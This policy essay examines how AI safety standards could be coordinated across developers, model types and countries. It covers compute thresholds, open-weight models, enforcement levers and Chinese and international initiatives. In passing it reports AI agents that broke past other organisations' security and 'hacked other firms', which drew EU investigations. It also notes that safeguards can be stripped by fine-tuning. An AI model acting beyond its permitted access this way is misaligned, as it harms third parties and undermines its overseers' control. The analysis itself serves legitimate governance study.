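Under the four-fifths rule, a few refusals don't prevent agreement in a large group, so a larger group is more likely to succeed if the standard is popular enough. If each developer accepts with probability 0.7, the chance of reaching four-fifths is 38% with ten developers and 24% with twenty. Adding developers makes the outcome more predictable, which helps a standard with support comfortably above the required share and hurts one with support below it.

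The calculation also treats every developer as equally important. If only three of the twenty can train a model capable of a particular harm, the probability that all three accept is 73%, whatever the other 17 do. It is harder to estimate how long those three will remain the only ones.

### When concentration at the frontier is enough

Agreement is much less difficult for dangers that only the most capable models pose, because only a handful of companies build those models. They can test for a new hacking ability before anyone else has a model with it. Going by the gap that Epoch AI measured in October 2026, they would then have about six or seven months before an open-weight model could do the same. An agreement among these companies could therefore give software companies time to repair weaknesses, though it would not permanently keep the ability out of other hands.

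For harms that older or smaller models can cause, such as fraud or unfair hiring decisions, an agreement among the leading developers covers only part of the problem. Far more companies can build such systems, and no committee could get all of them to consent. A standard for these uses has to rely on the law, as it does in Europe. With more developers, regulators have more inspections to do, but they don't need each developer's consent.

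The number of developers matters most when compliance is expensive and a company can profit by holding out. A promise to slow development is the clearest case, because one company that carries on could take the others' customers. A common format for incident reports costs little and gives a holdout almost no advantage, so some developers could adopt it even if many others did not. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019) gives the example of European rules that made electronics manufacturers stop using lead solder. Companies that complied had little to fear from those that did not, because noncompliant companies could not sell their products in the same market.

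Even a few developers who all want a standard may disagree about which one. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* uses a game in which two people would rather go to a concert together than alone, but one prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky. If one commits first, the other follows. If they choose at the same time, or keep holding out for their favourite, they may end up at different concerts. In the same game between two AI developers, agreement is close to certain only when one is clearly ahead. The leading AI companies are few but closely matched, so each can still hope that its own tests will become the standard.

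## Whether one standard can cover different kinds of AI

One safety test could suit ten companies that all sell chatbots, even if they disagree about who should write it and how strict it should be. But if three companies sell a chatbot, a robot controller and a downloadable model, the same rule may require something different of each, even if they all want a common standard. For the chatbot, "Stop the system if it behaves dangerously" means closing an account. For the robot, it means halting a mechanical arm without dropping whatever the arm is holding. The company that published the downloadable model can't stop copies that run on other people's computers.

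An accuracy test for a translation service may be useless for the cameras of a self-driving car. Pouget and Zuhdi (2024), in *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act*, point out that AI covers several distinct ways of building software, and that a safety measure for some of them may not suit the rest. They want each standard to name the technologies and uses it covers. Having fewer developers would not remove the difficulty of writing one standard for all AI, because a single company can sell several kinds.

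### One duty in four cases

A standard might require developers to test a model before release and correct its faults afterwards. To correct a fault, somebody has to notice it, repair it and update every copy in use.

| | Who can test it before release | Who can notice a fault | Who can correct it everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model served only through its maker's interface | The maker | The maker and its customers | The maker |
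| Open-weight model | The maker | Mostly the people who run it | Nobody |
| Agent acting through a user's accounts | The maker, for some combinations of accounts | The user, the maker and the services involved | The maker can change the agent but not undo its actions |
| Model modified by another company | The maker tests the original and the other company tests the new version | Mostly the other company | Whoever controls the modified weights |

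The duty is easiest to meet when every customer uses a model on the developer's own computers. Anthropic could withdraw Mythos and Fable worldwide in June 2026 because nobody else had a copy. But each repair produces a model slightly different from the one that passed the test, and a developer can issue repairs every week.

*One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) deals with a similar problem in systems that developers retrain, where a test of one version does not describe the next. It therefore interprets the AI Act's duty to declare a high-risk system's accuracy as a duty to describe the whole training recipe. A developer would state in advance how often a run of the recipe misses its targets. For the recipes in the paper, a full audit takes minutes to hours of computing. A frontier model would need far more, so a standard might require a short set of tests after every update and the full set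 after large ones.

The developer of an open-weight model can publish a repaired version but cannot replace the copies people already have. How much this matters depends on whether the people using the model want the repair. Suppose 10,000 organisations run a model and 9,500 of them install the new version. If the fault made the model miscalculate medicine doses, the repair has removed most of the danger, and the other 500 have good reason to install it too. But if the fault let people obtain instructions for a weapon, anyone who wants the instructions will keep the old version.

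People can often remove a model's safeguards with a little extra training, so a test with the safeguards on measures a version that attackers won't use. The test before release therefore has to cover the modified versions users could make.

Emergency powers would also be less effective against open-weight models than hosted ones. According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), the planned SAFE AI Act would give the government authority to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Officials could shut down a hosted model within hours. They could order the developer of an open-weight model to stop offering downloads, but people who had already downloaded it would still have their copies.

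An agent that can use someone's email, calendar and bank account is hard to test because its maker does not know which services each user will connect. If users can choose from 20 services, there are 2²⁰, or more than a million, possible combinations. The maker can test the most common and the most dangerous ones. If the agent still sends money to a fraudster, the maker can repair the agent, but perhaps only the bank can recover the payment.

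For agents, the standard has to limit damage in advance, with spending caps, a request for confirmation before any action that is hard to reverse, and a log that both the user and the maker can read. According to the Office of Rep. Lieu, supporters of the House kill switch bill see a shutdown mechanism as a basic protection when agents act independently. Shutting down an agent would prevent further payments but would not recover money it had already spent.

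Agents can also harm people who never agreed to use them. Lehane writes that OpenAI wants companies to give prompt written notice when a model gets past another organisation's security during development or evaluation and reaches its protected systems. That proposal would have covered the Hugging Face breach. An agent that does the same while working for a customer would need a separate rule, and its developer might not find out unless the customer or the victim reported it.

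When a second company modifies a model, neither company can do all the safety work alone. A hospital supplier might fine-tune a general model (train it further) on messages from patients. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) gives an example in which fine-tuning lowers the rate at which a model recommends urgent care from 29.0% to 10.8%. The original maker's tests could not have found this fault because it did not exist yet. The supplier could find it, but might struggle to repair it without knowing how the maker trained the original.

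Pouget and Zuhdi note that safety standards usually assume one developer controls the data, the design and the testing. *Governance-as-Code* (2026) divides the work more realistically, so that a company building on another developer's model documents only what it controls, such as its fine-tuning data and the documents the system consults. Where the fine-tuning happens also affects how much control the original developer keeps. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) describes how makers of closed models keep the weights and charge other companies to fine-tune on the makers' infrastructure. A maker can then still withdraw a dangerous version, which it can't do if a company has downloaded an open-weight model and modified it on its own computers.

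### Europe's rule for companies that modify models

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company that modifies another developer's model takes on a developer's duties only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough sign of such a change, the Commission checks whether the modification used more than a third of the computation that went into the original model.

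For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is a third of that, or 10²⁵. The Commission chose a fraction because the same extra training data takes more computation on a larger model, so a fixed number would treat companies that modify large models more harshly. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original figure, and the model poses a systemic risk, the threshold becomes a third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. In this example, companies modifying the model would face a threshold three times stricter if its maker kept the original figure secret.

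A company that crosses the threshold must document only its modification and the data it used. If the original model posed a systemic risk, the company must also notify the Commission and assess and reduce that risk. The original developer's later fine-tuning never creates a new model, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025).

The European Commission accepts that few modifications may currently meet this test. The high threshold spares thousands of small companies from documenting models they barely changed, but the computation used in a change is a poor guide to its danger. Someone might remove a model's safeguards with 10²² operations, a thousandth of the threshold in the example. The one-third figure is only indicative, so the Commission could still decide that such a change had significantly raised the systemic risk, but only if it learned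 of the change.

The rules for high-risk systems use a different test. A company that substantially modifies such a system takes on all the duties of its provider, and the original provider must pass on known limitations where relevant. The law sets no numerical threshold for "substantial". The hospital supplier could therefore avoid the duties for general-purpose models and still become responsible for a high-risk medical system. That is reasonable, because the medical duties depend on the system's purpose rather than the amount of computation used to build it.

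*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) describes a proposal by Philipp Hacker and Matthias Holweg to sort modifications by type. Changing a model's standing instructions or lightly fine-tuning it would count as insubstantial, while heavy fine-tuning, training on human feedback and getting around its safeguards would count as substantial. This would catch dangerous changes that take little computation, though somebody would have to define "light" and "heavy". A standard could instead require whoever modifies a model to repeat the original safety tests and take over responsibility if the results changed by more than a set amount. If the tests included urgent cases, the model in the urgent-care example would fail however little computation its fine-tuning used.

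### Distillation, falling costs and the compute threshold

Laws that identify frontier models by training computation are based on the assumption that dangerous models take a lot of computation to train. Distillation weakens this assumption. In distillation, a developer has a strong model answer many questions, then trains a smaller model on the answers. The smaller model gains much of the strong model's ability without repeating the computation used to train it.

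Suppose the strong model took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train and the smaller one took 2 × 10²⁵. Only the strong model is above the American threshold of 10²⁶. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) counts the developer's own fine-tuning toward the total, as California's law does. It does not mention the computation behind another company's answers, and that computation would probably not count.

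*Beyond Training* (2026) lists four more ways to get frontier capabilities from a model below the threshold, which Pistillo and Villalobos identified:

- fine-tuning a smaller model that somebody has already trained
- reusing parts of existing models
- expanding an existing model
- giving the model much more computing power when it answers questions

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that none of the laws it compares attaches a duty to the computing power a model uses while answering. It also reports that regulators have no independent way to check the training figures companies report, or to find training runs they leave out.

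More efficient methods have a similar effect even when nobody copies anything. If they cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third each year, an ability that took 3 × 10²⁶ operations in 2026 would take about 3.3 × 10²⁵ in 2028. A fixed threshold would no longer cover it, although the danger would be the same.

Figures from 2026 suggest that dangerous abilities spread quickly. According to *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026), Britain's AI Security Institute estimated in July that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. That is close to the gap Epoch AI measured in October. Neither estimate shows how the open-weight developers caught up, and some may have spent enough on training to exceed the thresholds anyway.

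The obvious alternative is to tie duties to what a model can do, as Lehane asks. Such rules would cover a distilled model as well as an expensive one, and would spare a large but harmless model. But they depend on good tests. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that the severe-risk evaluations and outside audits in OpenAI's own federal blueprint rely on methods that do not yet exist. Developers also have an incentive not to look very hard for abilities that would bring them more duties.

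Computation is a useful measure because a developer can estimate it before training starts, but the EU does not rely on it alone. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will pass 10²⁵ operations, and the law then presumes that the model is among the most capable. The developer can contest this with benchmark results, but not by pointing to its safeguards. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

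This design is better than either test alone, because the computation test gives an early warning and the capability test decides difficult cases. The FRONTIER Act is less flexible. It requires an official to review its threshold at least every two years and consider better methods, but its update clause allows only increases. A higher threshold would spare ordinary developers as training runs grow, but distillation and falling costs may make a lower one necessary.

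### A common core with modules

Engineers in other industries have handled variety by writing a general standard and then adapting it. IEC 61508, the international standard for the safety of electronic systems, sorts safety functions into four levels according to the risk if they fail, and requires stricter measures at higher levels. Carmakers adapted this approach in ISO 26262, and IEC 62304 takes a similar one for medical software. An engineer who moves from brakes to insulin pumps has to learn new tests but can think about risk in the same way.

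Standards for a single sector can be exact, because they don't have to fit every product, as a purely general AI standard would have to by being vague. The European specifications for HIV tests that Pouget and Zuhdi describe, for example, set the number of experiments, who should carry them out and the score a test must reach. But nobody can write a sector standard for a general-purpose model sold to hospitals, banks and schools. If each sector tested the model from scratch, its maker would repeat much of the same work.

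A common core could cover what every developer is able to do:

- use the same definitions and report incidents in the same form
- test for the same severe dangers before release
- record known faults and pass them on to companies that build on the model

Modules would then add duties that fit how people access and use the system. The module for hosted models could require monitoring and quick withdrawal, and the module for open-weight models could require a test with the safeguards removed. Agents would need limits on their permissions, and companies that modify models would have to repeat the safety tests. The hospital supplier would follow the core, the module for modified models and a medical module.

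Medical software already has a rule much like the one for modified models. Under IEC 62304, a manufacturer that builds ready-made software into a device must use the supplier's documents to assess the software's safety. If the documents are inadequate, the manufacturer needs its own controls, risk analysis and tests. An AI standard could copy this rule almost directly, which would give suppliers a commercial reason to write better documents.

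Rules about outcomes suit the core because they can apply to products that work in different ways. "No more than one unauthorised payment in 10,000 tasks" makes sense for any agent, whoever built its model. The developer of a model that runs on other people's computers cannot follow a rule about methods such as "monitor every conversation". Rules about methods are still needed for disasters too rare to measure. No developer can prove by testing that thieves will steal its model's weights less than once in a century, so the module for hosted models would have to specify how to protect the weights.

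IEC 61508 is a limited engineering precedent for an AI standard. It works for ordinary software because engineers can break a program into parts and check each one. They can't do this with a large neural network, and the standard's software part recommends against using AI in safety-critical systems. The core of an AI standard would therefore have to rely more on testing the whole system and limiting what it can do.

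Dividing a standard into modules also creates problems at the boundaries. A company might describe its agent as a chatbot to get the lighter module, or a fault might be missed because each of two modules was written on the assumption that the other covered it. *Governance-as-Code* offers some evidence that a modular check is workable. It turns the AI Act's technical requirements into 43 criteria that a computer can check, grouped into six modules, and compares the results with a manual audit by experts. But it covered only two business systems, and neither the criteria nor the audit could settle how much risk was acceptable.

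### Open-weight models

The hardest argument about whether duties should differ between kinds of AI concerns open-weight models. American policy has moved towards lighter duties for them. In August 2026 the White House exempted them from its voluntary review of new models, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). Unnamed sources told reporters that only closed American models with "state-of-the-art" cyber abilities would go through the review, though an open-weight model might face it later after a leap in ability (*白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型*, Xinhua, 2026).

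Supporters of equal duties can argue that an attack does the same harm whether the attacker rented the model or downloaded it. An exemption for open-weight models would also let developers avoid review by publishing the weights. A Senate bill from 2025 would close this gap by counting an open-source release as deployment. Its duties would apply to any system above 10²⁶ operations, with a penalty of $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. The FRONTIER Act would treat the release of a frontier model's weights as a substantial modification if the change calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk.

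The EU takes a middle position. Developers of free and open-source models do not have to write technical documents for regulators or for companies that build on their models, partly because anyone can inspect the models. They still need a copyright policy and a summary of their training data. The exemption doesn't cover models that pose a systemic risk. It also doesn't cover developers that charge for their models or ban commercial use, so many models that people call "open" would not qualify.

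Opponents of equal duties argue that some of these duties would in effect ban open-weight models. No developer can monitor every use of a model it has given away, or recall it. If the law required both, developers could comply only by not publishing the model. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, makes this accusation against Anthropic, which has never released an open-weight model. In his view, the company opposes a ban but would forbid everything that makes such models good. Anthropic and Nvidia both say they oppose blanket bans (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models*, 2026), so the dispute is about what conditions to place on these models.

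Nvidia organised an open letter in July defending open weights. OpenAI and Google signed it after a few days, but Anthropic did not. OpenAI's Lehane wants to keep frontier safety rules from becoming "open-weights policy by another name", because most open models compete on cost, control and speed rather than at the frontier. Neither company is neutral, since Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models and OpenAI competes with Anthropic.

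There are also legal and strategic objections. It is unclear whether American courts would treat model weights as speech, and Vagle's *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (2026) argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections either way. Most capable open-weight models are Chinese, so strict American duties might mainly reduce the supply of American alternatives. Partly for this reason, the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026) proposes a safe harbour for open weights. In *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem* (2026), danielms, who works for a company that serves such models, considers self-improving AI at the frontier the more urgent danger and does not think stopping it requires a ban on open weights.

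Both sides have a good argument, but one concerns duties after release and the other concerns duties before it. A rule requiring that developers be able to recall their models would ban open-weight models, including harmless ones, but a limit on harm before release would not. Suppose no model may give useful help in more than 2% of attempts to get instructions for a weapon. A hosted model that scores 1% with its safeguards and 30% without them would pass. If its weights were open, it should be scored at 30% and fail, because users can remove the safeguards. A translation model that scores 0% either way could be released with open weights, and its developer would have no further duties of this kind.

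For the most dangerous models, this limit would amount to a ban on open release, and its supporters should admit it. The ban would do less good if people could already download another model that scored 30%. A regulator could therefore measure only the danger a new release adds to what is already available. That would be fairer to the developer being assessed, but the least careful developer anywhere in the world could then raise the limit for everyone else by releasing a more dangerous model.

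## How reluctant developers could be brought in

If a careless developer can raise the accepted level of danger for everyone else, a standard has to reach companies that would rather not adopt it. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which signatories can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, makes it fairly clear which companies those are.

### Who signed the European code

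In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and many small European companies. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta, Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek were not on the list. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) had reported 26 signatories at the start, so the list had shrunk, but it still included all the large companies Euronews named.

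Meta refused to sign the EU's AI code in July 2025. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, complained that the code created legal uncertainties and included measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says It Won’t Sign EU’s AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025). xAI signed only the safety chapter because it considered the other parts harmful to innovation and the copyright rules an overreach. It probably would not have signed at all if the code had combined safety and copyright in one package.

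A less demanding code attracts more companies. By the end of July 2026, more than 180 organisations had signed a separate EU code on labelling AI-generated content, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). Far more companies have a use for the labelling code, so the two totals aren't a fair comparison of popularity.

Companies that do not sign the code must justify their own methods and have no seat on the taskforce where signatories and the AI Office work out how to apply it. When the code came out, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could also expect smaller fines.

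The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Some developers of the most advanced models had to describe how they prevent model theft and how much access they give outside evaluators. Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Commission did not name these developers and that it skipped some companies because it was already in close contact with them. The Commission also questioned more than 30 companies about copyright.

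Companies that signed have still faced questions after an accident. In October, Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, both full signatories, after their agents hacked other firms. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such cases. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission asked both companies in November for more details, including how many incidents had happened and what the companies had changed since.

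Meta has faced no visible consequences for refusing to sign. It released a new flagship model, Muse Wonder, in October. *Έτοιμη να αποδεχθεί τις δεσμεύσεις της Meta η Κομισιόν* (Κωστάκη, 2026) reports that on 30 November the Commission confirmed Meta had told it about the coming European launch of its Muse agent. The Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers since August, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Developers will still have little to lose by staying out unless the Commission uses those powers on a company that has neither signed nor shown an equally good method of its own.

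### Access to a large market

The law professor Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 for the way EU rules spread to other countries without a treaty. A company that wants European customers has to follow European rules, and it follows them everywhere if that costs less than making a separate European version. Apple opposed a European law that required a common charging port, but in 2023 it began putting that port on new iPhones worldwide.

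Suppose a developer earns €200 million a year in Europe. Meeting a safety standard in all its products would cost €50 million, and running a separate European version that met it would cost €80 million. The developer would apply the standard worldwide, since that is cheaper. If a separate version cost only €20 million, only Europeans would benefit from the standard. If the developer earned just €10 million in Europe, it would leave.

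Requirements for how a developer trains and tests a model are likely to spread in this way, because the developer usually trains one model for the whole world. A label or content filter is much easier to switch on in only one region. Companies can also withhold a product from a region. In 2024 Meta kept its new image-reading Llama models out of Europe, blaming unpredictable regulation, and the Llama 3.2 licence gave companies based in the EU no right to use them.

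### Government purchasing

A government that buys only from companies that meet a standard can also influence private customers. Timothy Simcoe and Michael Toffel found in 2014 that when Californian cities required their own new buildings to meet a green building standard, private property developers in those cities began using it more. The public contracts had given local architects and builders a reason to learn the standard. Requiring public hospitals to buy only tested AI could similarly create a supply of testers that private hospitals could use.

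Purchasing rules have little effect on a developer that doesn't need the government's money. Australia banned DeepSeek's products from government devices in February 2025. The ban protected official data, but DeepSeek probably lost very little money because its chatbot was free.

### Lawsuits and insurance

A safe harbour gives companies that fear being sued a reason to follow a standard. Under a 2018 Ohio law, a company that follows a recognised cybersecurity standard has a defence if someone sues it for failing to prevent a data breach. The company can choose from several standards, including NIST's cybersecurity framework.

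How much such a defence is worth depends on the developer's risk of losing in court. If a developer has a 2% chance each year of having to pay $500 million, complete protection is worth about $10 million a year, and the developer should accept any standard that costs less. If the chance is only 0.1%, protection is worth $500,000 a year, and the developer may prefer to take the risk. Stricter liability therefore makes a safe harbour more attractive, though it has no value to a developer that the courts cannot reach.

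Insurers can apply similar pressure through prices and conditions. After heavy losses from ransomware around 2020, many cyber insurers refused to cover companies that let staff log in with only a password. An AI insurer could likewise charge less to insure an agent that had passed a standard test, or refuse to cover one that hadn't.

But insurers need past claims to set a price, and AI has produced few. A fault in one popular model could also cause thousands of claims at once. In late 2025 several large American insurers asked regulators to let them exclude AI risks from ordinary business policies. A developer can also go without insurance unless a law or a customer requires it.

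### Suppliers and the payment-card standard

Most developers depend on a few companies for chips and cloud computing, and those suppliers can attach safety conditions to their contracts. In 2024, Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, and the two companies signed an agreement on secure and responsible AI with the support of the US and UAE governments. G42 needed American technology, so it had a strong reason to accept.

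A supplier has limited power when customers can go elsewhere. Amazon stopped hosting the social network Parler in January 2021 because of violent posts, but Parler was back online with another host about a month later. Google, Microsoft and Amazon also compete with some of the developers that rent their computers, so they could use safety as an excuse to hold back a rival.

The payment-card industry shows how far a private standard can spread through contracts. Five card companies, including Visa and Mastercard, require anyone who handles card details to follow the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard, or PCI DSS. Its twelve main requirements include encrypting card numbers sent over public networks. A card company's contract binds the bank that processes a shop's payments, and the bank's contract binds the shop. If the shop breaks the rules, the card company charges the bank, which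 normally passes the cost on to the shop. Shops have trouble avoiding these contracts because few can afford to refuse cards.

Visa and its partners introduced the first version of the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard in 2004, at first relying on contracts alone to enforce it. In early 2006, only about 12% of the largest American merchants had shown that they complied. Visa then offered banks $20 million in rewards and threatened to fine them up to $25,000 a month for each large merchant that had not complied. By the end of 2007, the share had reached 77%.

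Companies were much worse at staying compliant. Verizon, which sells security assessments, checked businesses between their annual assessments and found that 55.4% met every requirement in 2016, but only 27.9% did in 2019. The share rose to 43.4% in 2020. Verizon's customers may not be typical, and a business that misses one requirement out of hundreds may still be fairly secure. Even so, an annual certificate was a poor guide to conduct during the rest of the year. The retailer Target passed its assessment in September 2013, and within three months hackers had stolen the details of about 40 million cards.

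AI has no single network that every developer must join to get paid. App stores and cloud companies are the closest equivalents for hosted models. They could require proof of testing before offering a model, but would need to keep checking throughout the year to avoid Visa's problem.

### Promises that wait for others

In a Stag Hunt, a developer is willing to be careful if its rivals are too. Such a developer can make a promise that takes effect only when enough rivals have joined, so it need not fear being the only one to slow down.

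It is hard to decide how many developers must sign before a conditional promise takes effect. If six leading developers all have to sign, each has a veto. If five are enough, each may hope to be the one that doesn't sign and benefits from the others' restraint without accepting any limits itself. The promise also needs enforcement after it takes effect, since a developer in a Prisoner's Dilemma would still gain by breaking it.

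The Kyoto Protocol on climate change could take effect only if it included developed countries responsible for at least 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. The United States, the group's largest emitter, had produced about 36%, and Russia about 17%. When the United States withdrew in 2001, the remaining countries could reach only about 47% without Russia, so Russia could block the treaty. Russia joined in 2004, and the treaty took effect the following year without the United States.

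The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer worked better. To take effect, it needed at least 11 countries that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's consumption of ozone-depleting chemicals. Members also agreed to restrict trade in those chemicals with countries that stayed out, so joining became more attractive as membership grew. Eventually every country joined. An AI agreement could copy this by closing members' markets to untested models, but governments would have to be involved, because companies can't impose trade restrictions.

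### China's standards and its companies' promises

China already has numerical pass marks for AI safety, which most Western AI standards lack. In February 2024 its national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, issued basic safety requirements for generative AI services. A developer has to prepare at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. When testers check a random sample of 1,000 or more by hand, at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions, but no more than 5% of a sample of harmless ones.

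A national standard based on this document took effect in November 2025. It is formally only recommended, but Chinese officials use these requirements when deciding whether to register a service for public use. They had registered 346 services by the end of March 2025. This use in registration gives the standard a regulator's backing. It also has a performance threshold, though a 10% failure rate would be far too high for questions about weapons.

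The 31 risks only partly match those in Western standards. They include discrimination, invasion of privacy and theft of trade secrets, which a European regulator would recognise, but the first group covers violations of "core socialist values", such as inciting people to overthrow the government. A Western developer could adopt the testing method but could hardly accept all the test questions.

Chinese rules are closer to American and European ones in some other areas. Since September 2025, China has required AI-generated content to carry both visible labels and labels hidden in the file's data. The EU's labelling rules also require visible labels and machine-readable marks. Version 2.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, from September 2025, covers loss of control and the misuse of AI to make biological or chemical weapons, two of the main concerns of American and European frontier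 rules. It gives guidance on these dangers but sets no pass marks.

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Huawei, signed safety commitments organised by a domestic industry alliance. They promised to have safety teams, attack their own models to find faults, protect data and infrastructure, and be more open about risks. Most of this resembles what Western companies promised in Seoul, but it omits the promise to publish thresholds and hold back a model that crosses them.

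Three Chinese developers, Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI, signed the Seoul commitments, but none was among the twelve companies that METR counted in December 2025 as having published frameworks. The two countries' companies therefore agree more on how to manage risk than on when to stop development.

### Calls for international standards

On 21 September 2026 a group of leaders asked companies to accept compulsory testing before release and independent evaluation. They also asked governments to coordinate common standards and share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards and verify compliance. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) listed leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported 21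 countries a day later.

The list included Germany, Kenya, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, so support reached well beyond Europe. But The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI* (2026) noted that the United States and China were missing, and nearly all frontier developers are based in those two countries.

At the UN Security Council on 23 September, Sam Altman of OpenAI called for common standards for measuring what frontier models can do and assessing their risks, and for faster ways to report and classify incidents (Xinhua, *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI*, 2026). Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted evaluation systems that states could use to assess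 frontier models for themselves.

Altman's call is a sign that at least one leading developer would not resist international standards in principle, but it did not bind OpenAI or anyone else. The American government opposed the idea. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that President Trump has dismissed the existential risks of AI as a "hoax". Uuk's November newsletter cites a Financial Times report that the EU was renewing its push for a global pact after Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the midterms.

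Nine countries and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) on 9 November. They committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities establish or recognise. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but Google, Meta and xAI did not. Seven of the nine companies had already signed the EU's code, and the other two, Hugging Face and Synthesia, are not frontier developers. The declaration therefore strengthened the commitments of willing companies but did not bring in any of the frontier developers that had stayed out of the code.

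### The same standard or mutual recognition

Countries can cooperate without identical standards. If every country used the same tests and pass mark, a developer would have to satisfy only one set of requirements, but all the countries would first have to agree on them, including what counts as harmful speech.

Under mutual recognition, each country keeps its own rules but accepts other countries' approvals or test results. Suppose Japan allows a model to give dangerous help in 2% of attempts and Canada allows 1%. If they accept each other's approvals, a model that gives such help in 1.5% of attempts can be approved in Japan and then released in Canada. Developers would have a reason to seek approval in the most lenient country. If the two countries accept only each other's test results, Canada can reject the model based on a Japanese laboratory's test, and the developer still avoids paying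 for a second test.

The European Union and the United States accept each other's inspections of drug factories, but each decides for itself which medicines to approve. They signed the original agreement in 1998, but the US Food and Drug Administration did not finish assessing every EU country's inspectors until 2019. Accepting a foreign test requires trusting the people who carried it out, and that trust would be especially hard to build between the United States and China.

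National AI institutes have begun to compare their methods. In 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes led joint tests of Meta's Llama 3.1 model and found that seemingly minor differences in method could affect the results. In 2025 several institutes tested two models in ten languages and found that safeguards were often somewhat weaker in languages other than English. These exercises are the right preparation for recognition, though they don't yet amount to it. The Paris signatories also agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format.

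Different groups of countries may suit different parts of a standard. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* suggests that like-minded countries could set safety thresholds, because they share values and can move quickly. The United States and China would do better to start with process standards, such as plans for responding to incidents. A group open to every country would be slower but more legitimate, and could work on shared methods.

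Existing institutions could help a standard spread, as the Future of Humanity Institute argued in its summary of Cihon's 2019 report. World Trade Organization rules, for example, generally require members to base technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist. These rules push governments that already want to regulate towards the international standard, but they can't force a government to regulate its developers.

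### Developers with no local office

The hardest developer to bring in is one that has no office or staff in the country and gives its weights away. The AI Act requires developers outside the EU to appoint a representative in the EU, though it exempts free and open-source models that pose no systemic risk. Mätzler reports that the AI Office now expects developers to have appointed one. But a regulator may be unable to collect a fine from a company with no property in Europe. When the Dutch privacy authority fined the American facial recognition company Clearview AI €30.5 million in 2024, Clearview replied that it had no place of business in the EU and that the fine was unenforceable.

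When the Italian privacy authority asked DeepSeek in January 2025 how it used personal data, the company gave a similar answer, saying that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. Its app disappeared from the Italian app stores, but anyone in Italy could still download the model weights.

| Lever | Developer with customers and offices in the country | Developer with no office and free weights |
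|---|---|---|
| Market access | It can lose sales or pay fines | Officials can block its app, but not copies people already have |
| Government purchasing | It can lose contracts | Only companies that sell services built on the model can lose contracts |
| Liability and insurance | It can face lawsuits and higher premiums | Mostly the companies that use the model face them |
| Cloud and chip suppliers | They can refuse service | They can refuse before training, and cloud companies can decline to offer the model afterwards |
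| Conditional promises | It can join if it wants to | It can join if it wants to |

Most of the methods that still work put pressure on companies other than the developer. A bank in Frankfurt that uses a foreign open-weight model has European customers, European insurance and a European regulator. If the bank must show that the model passed a test, the developer has some reason to help, and another company can run the test if the developer refuses. Websites that host models could also require test results before listing a model. Hugging Face, which hosts a large share of models, signed the Paris Declaration, though the declaration does not oblige it to require test results.

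None of this would stop a criminal who runs the model privately. Restricting access to chips could, but only if it prevented the developer from training the model, and it is less effective when the developer can buy other chips or manage with fewer.

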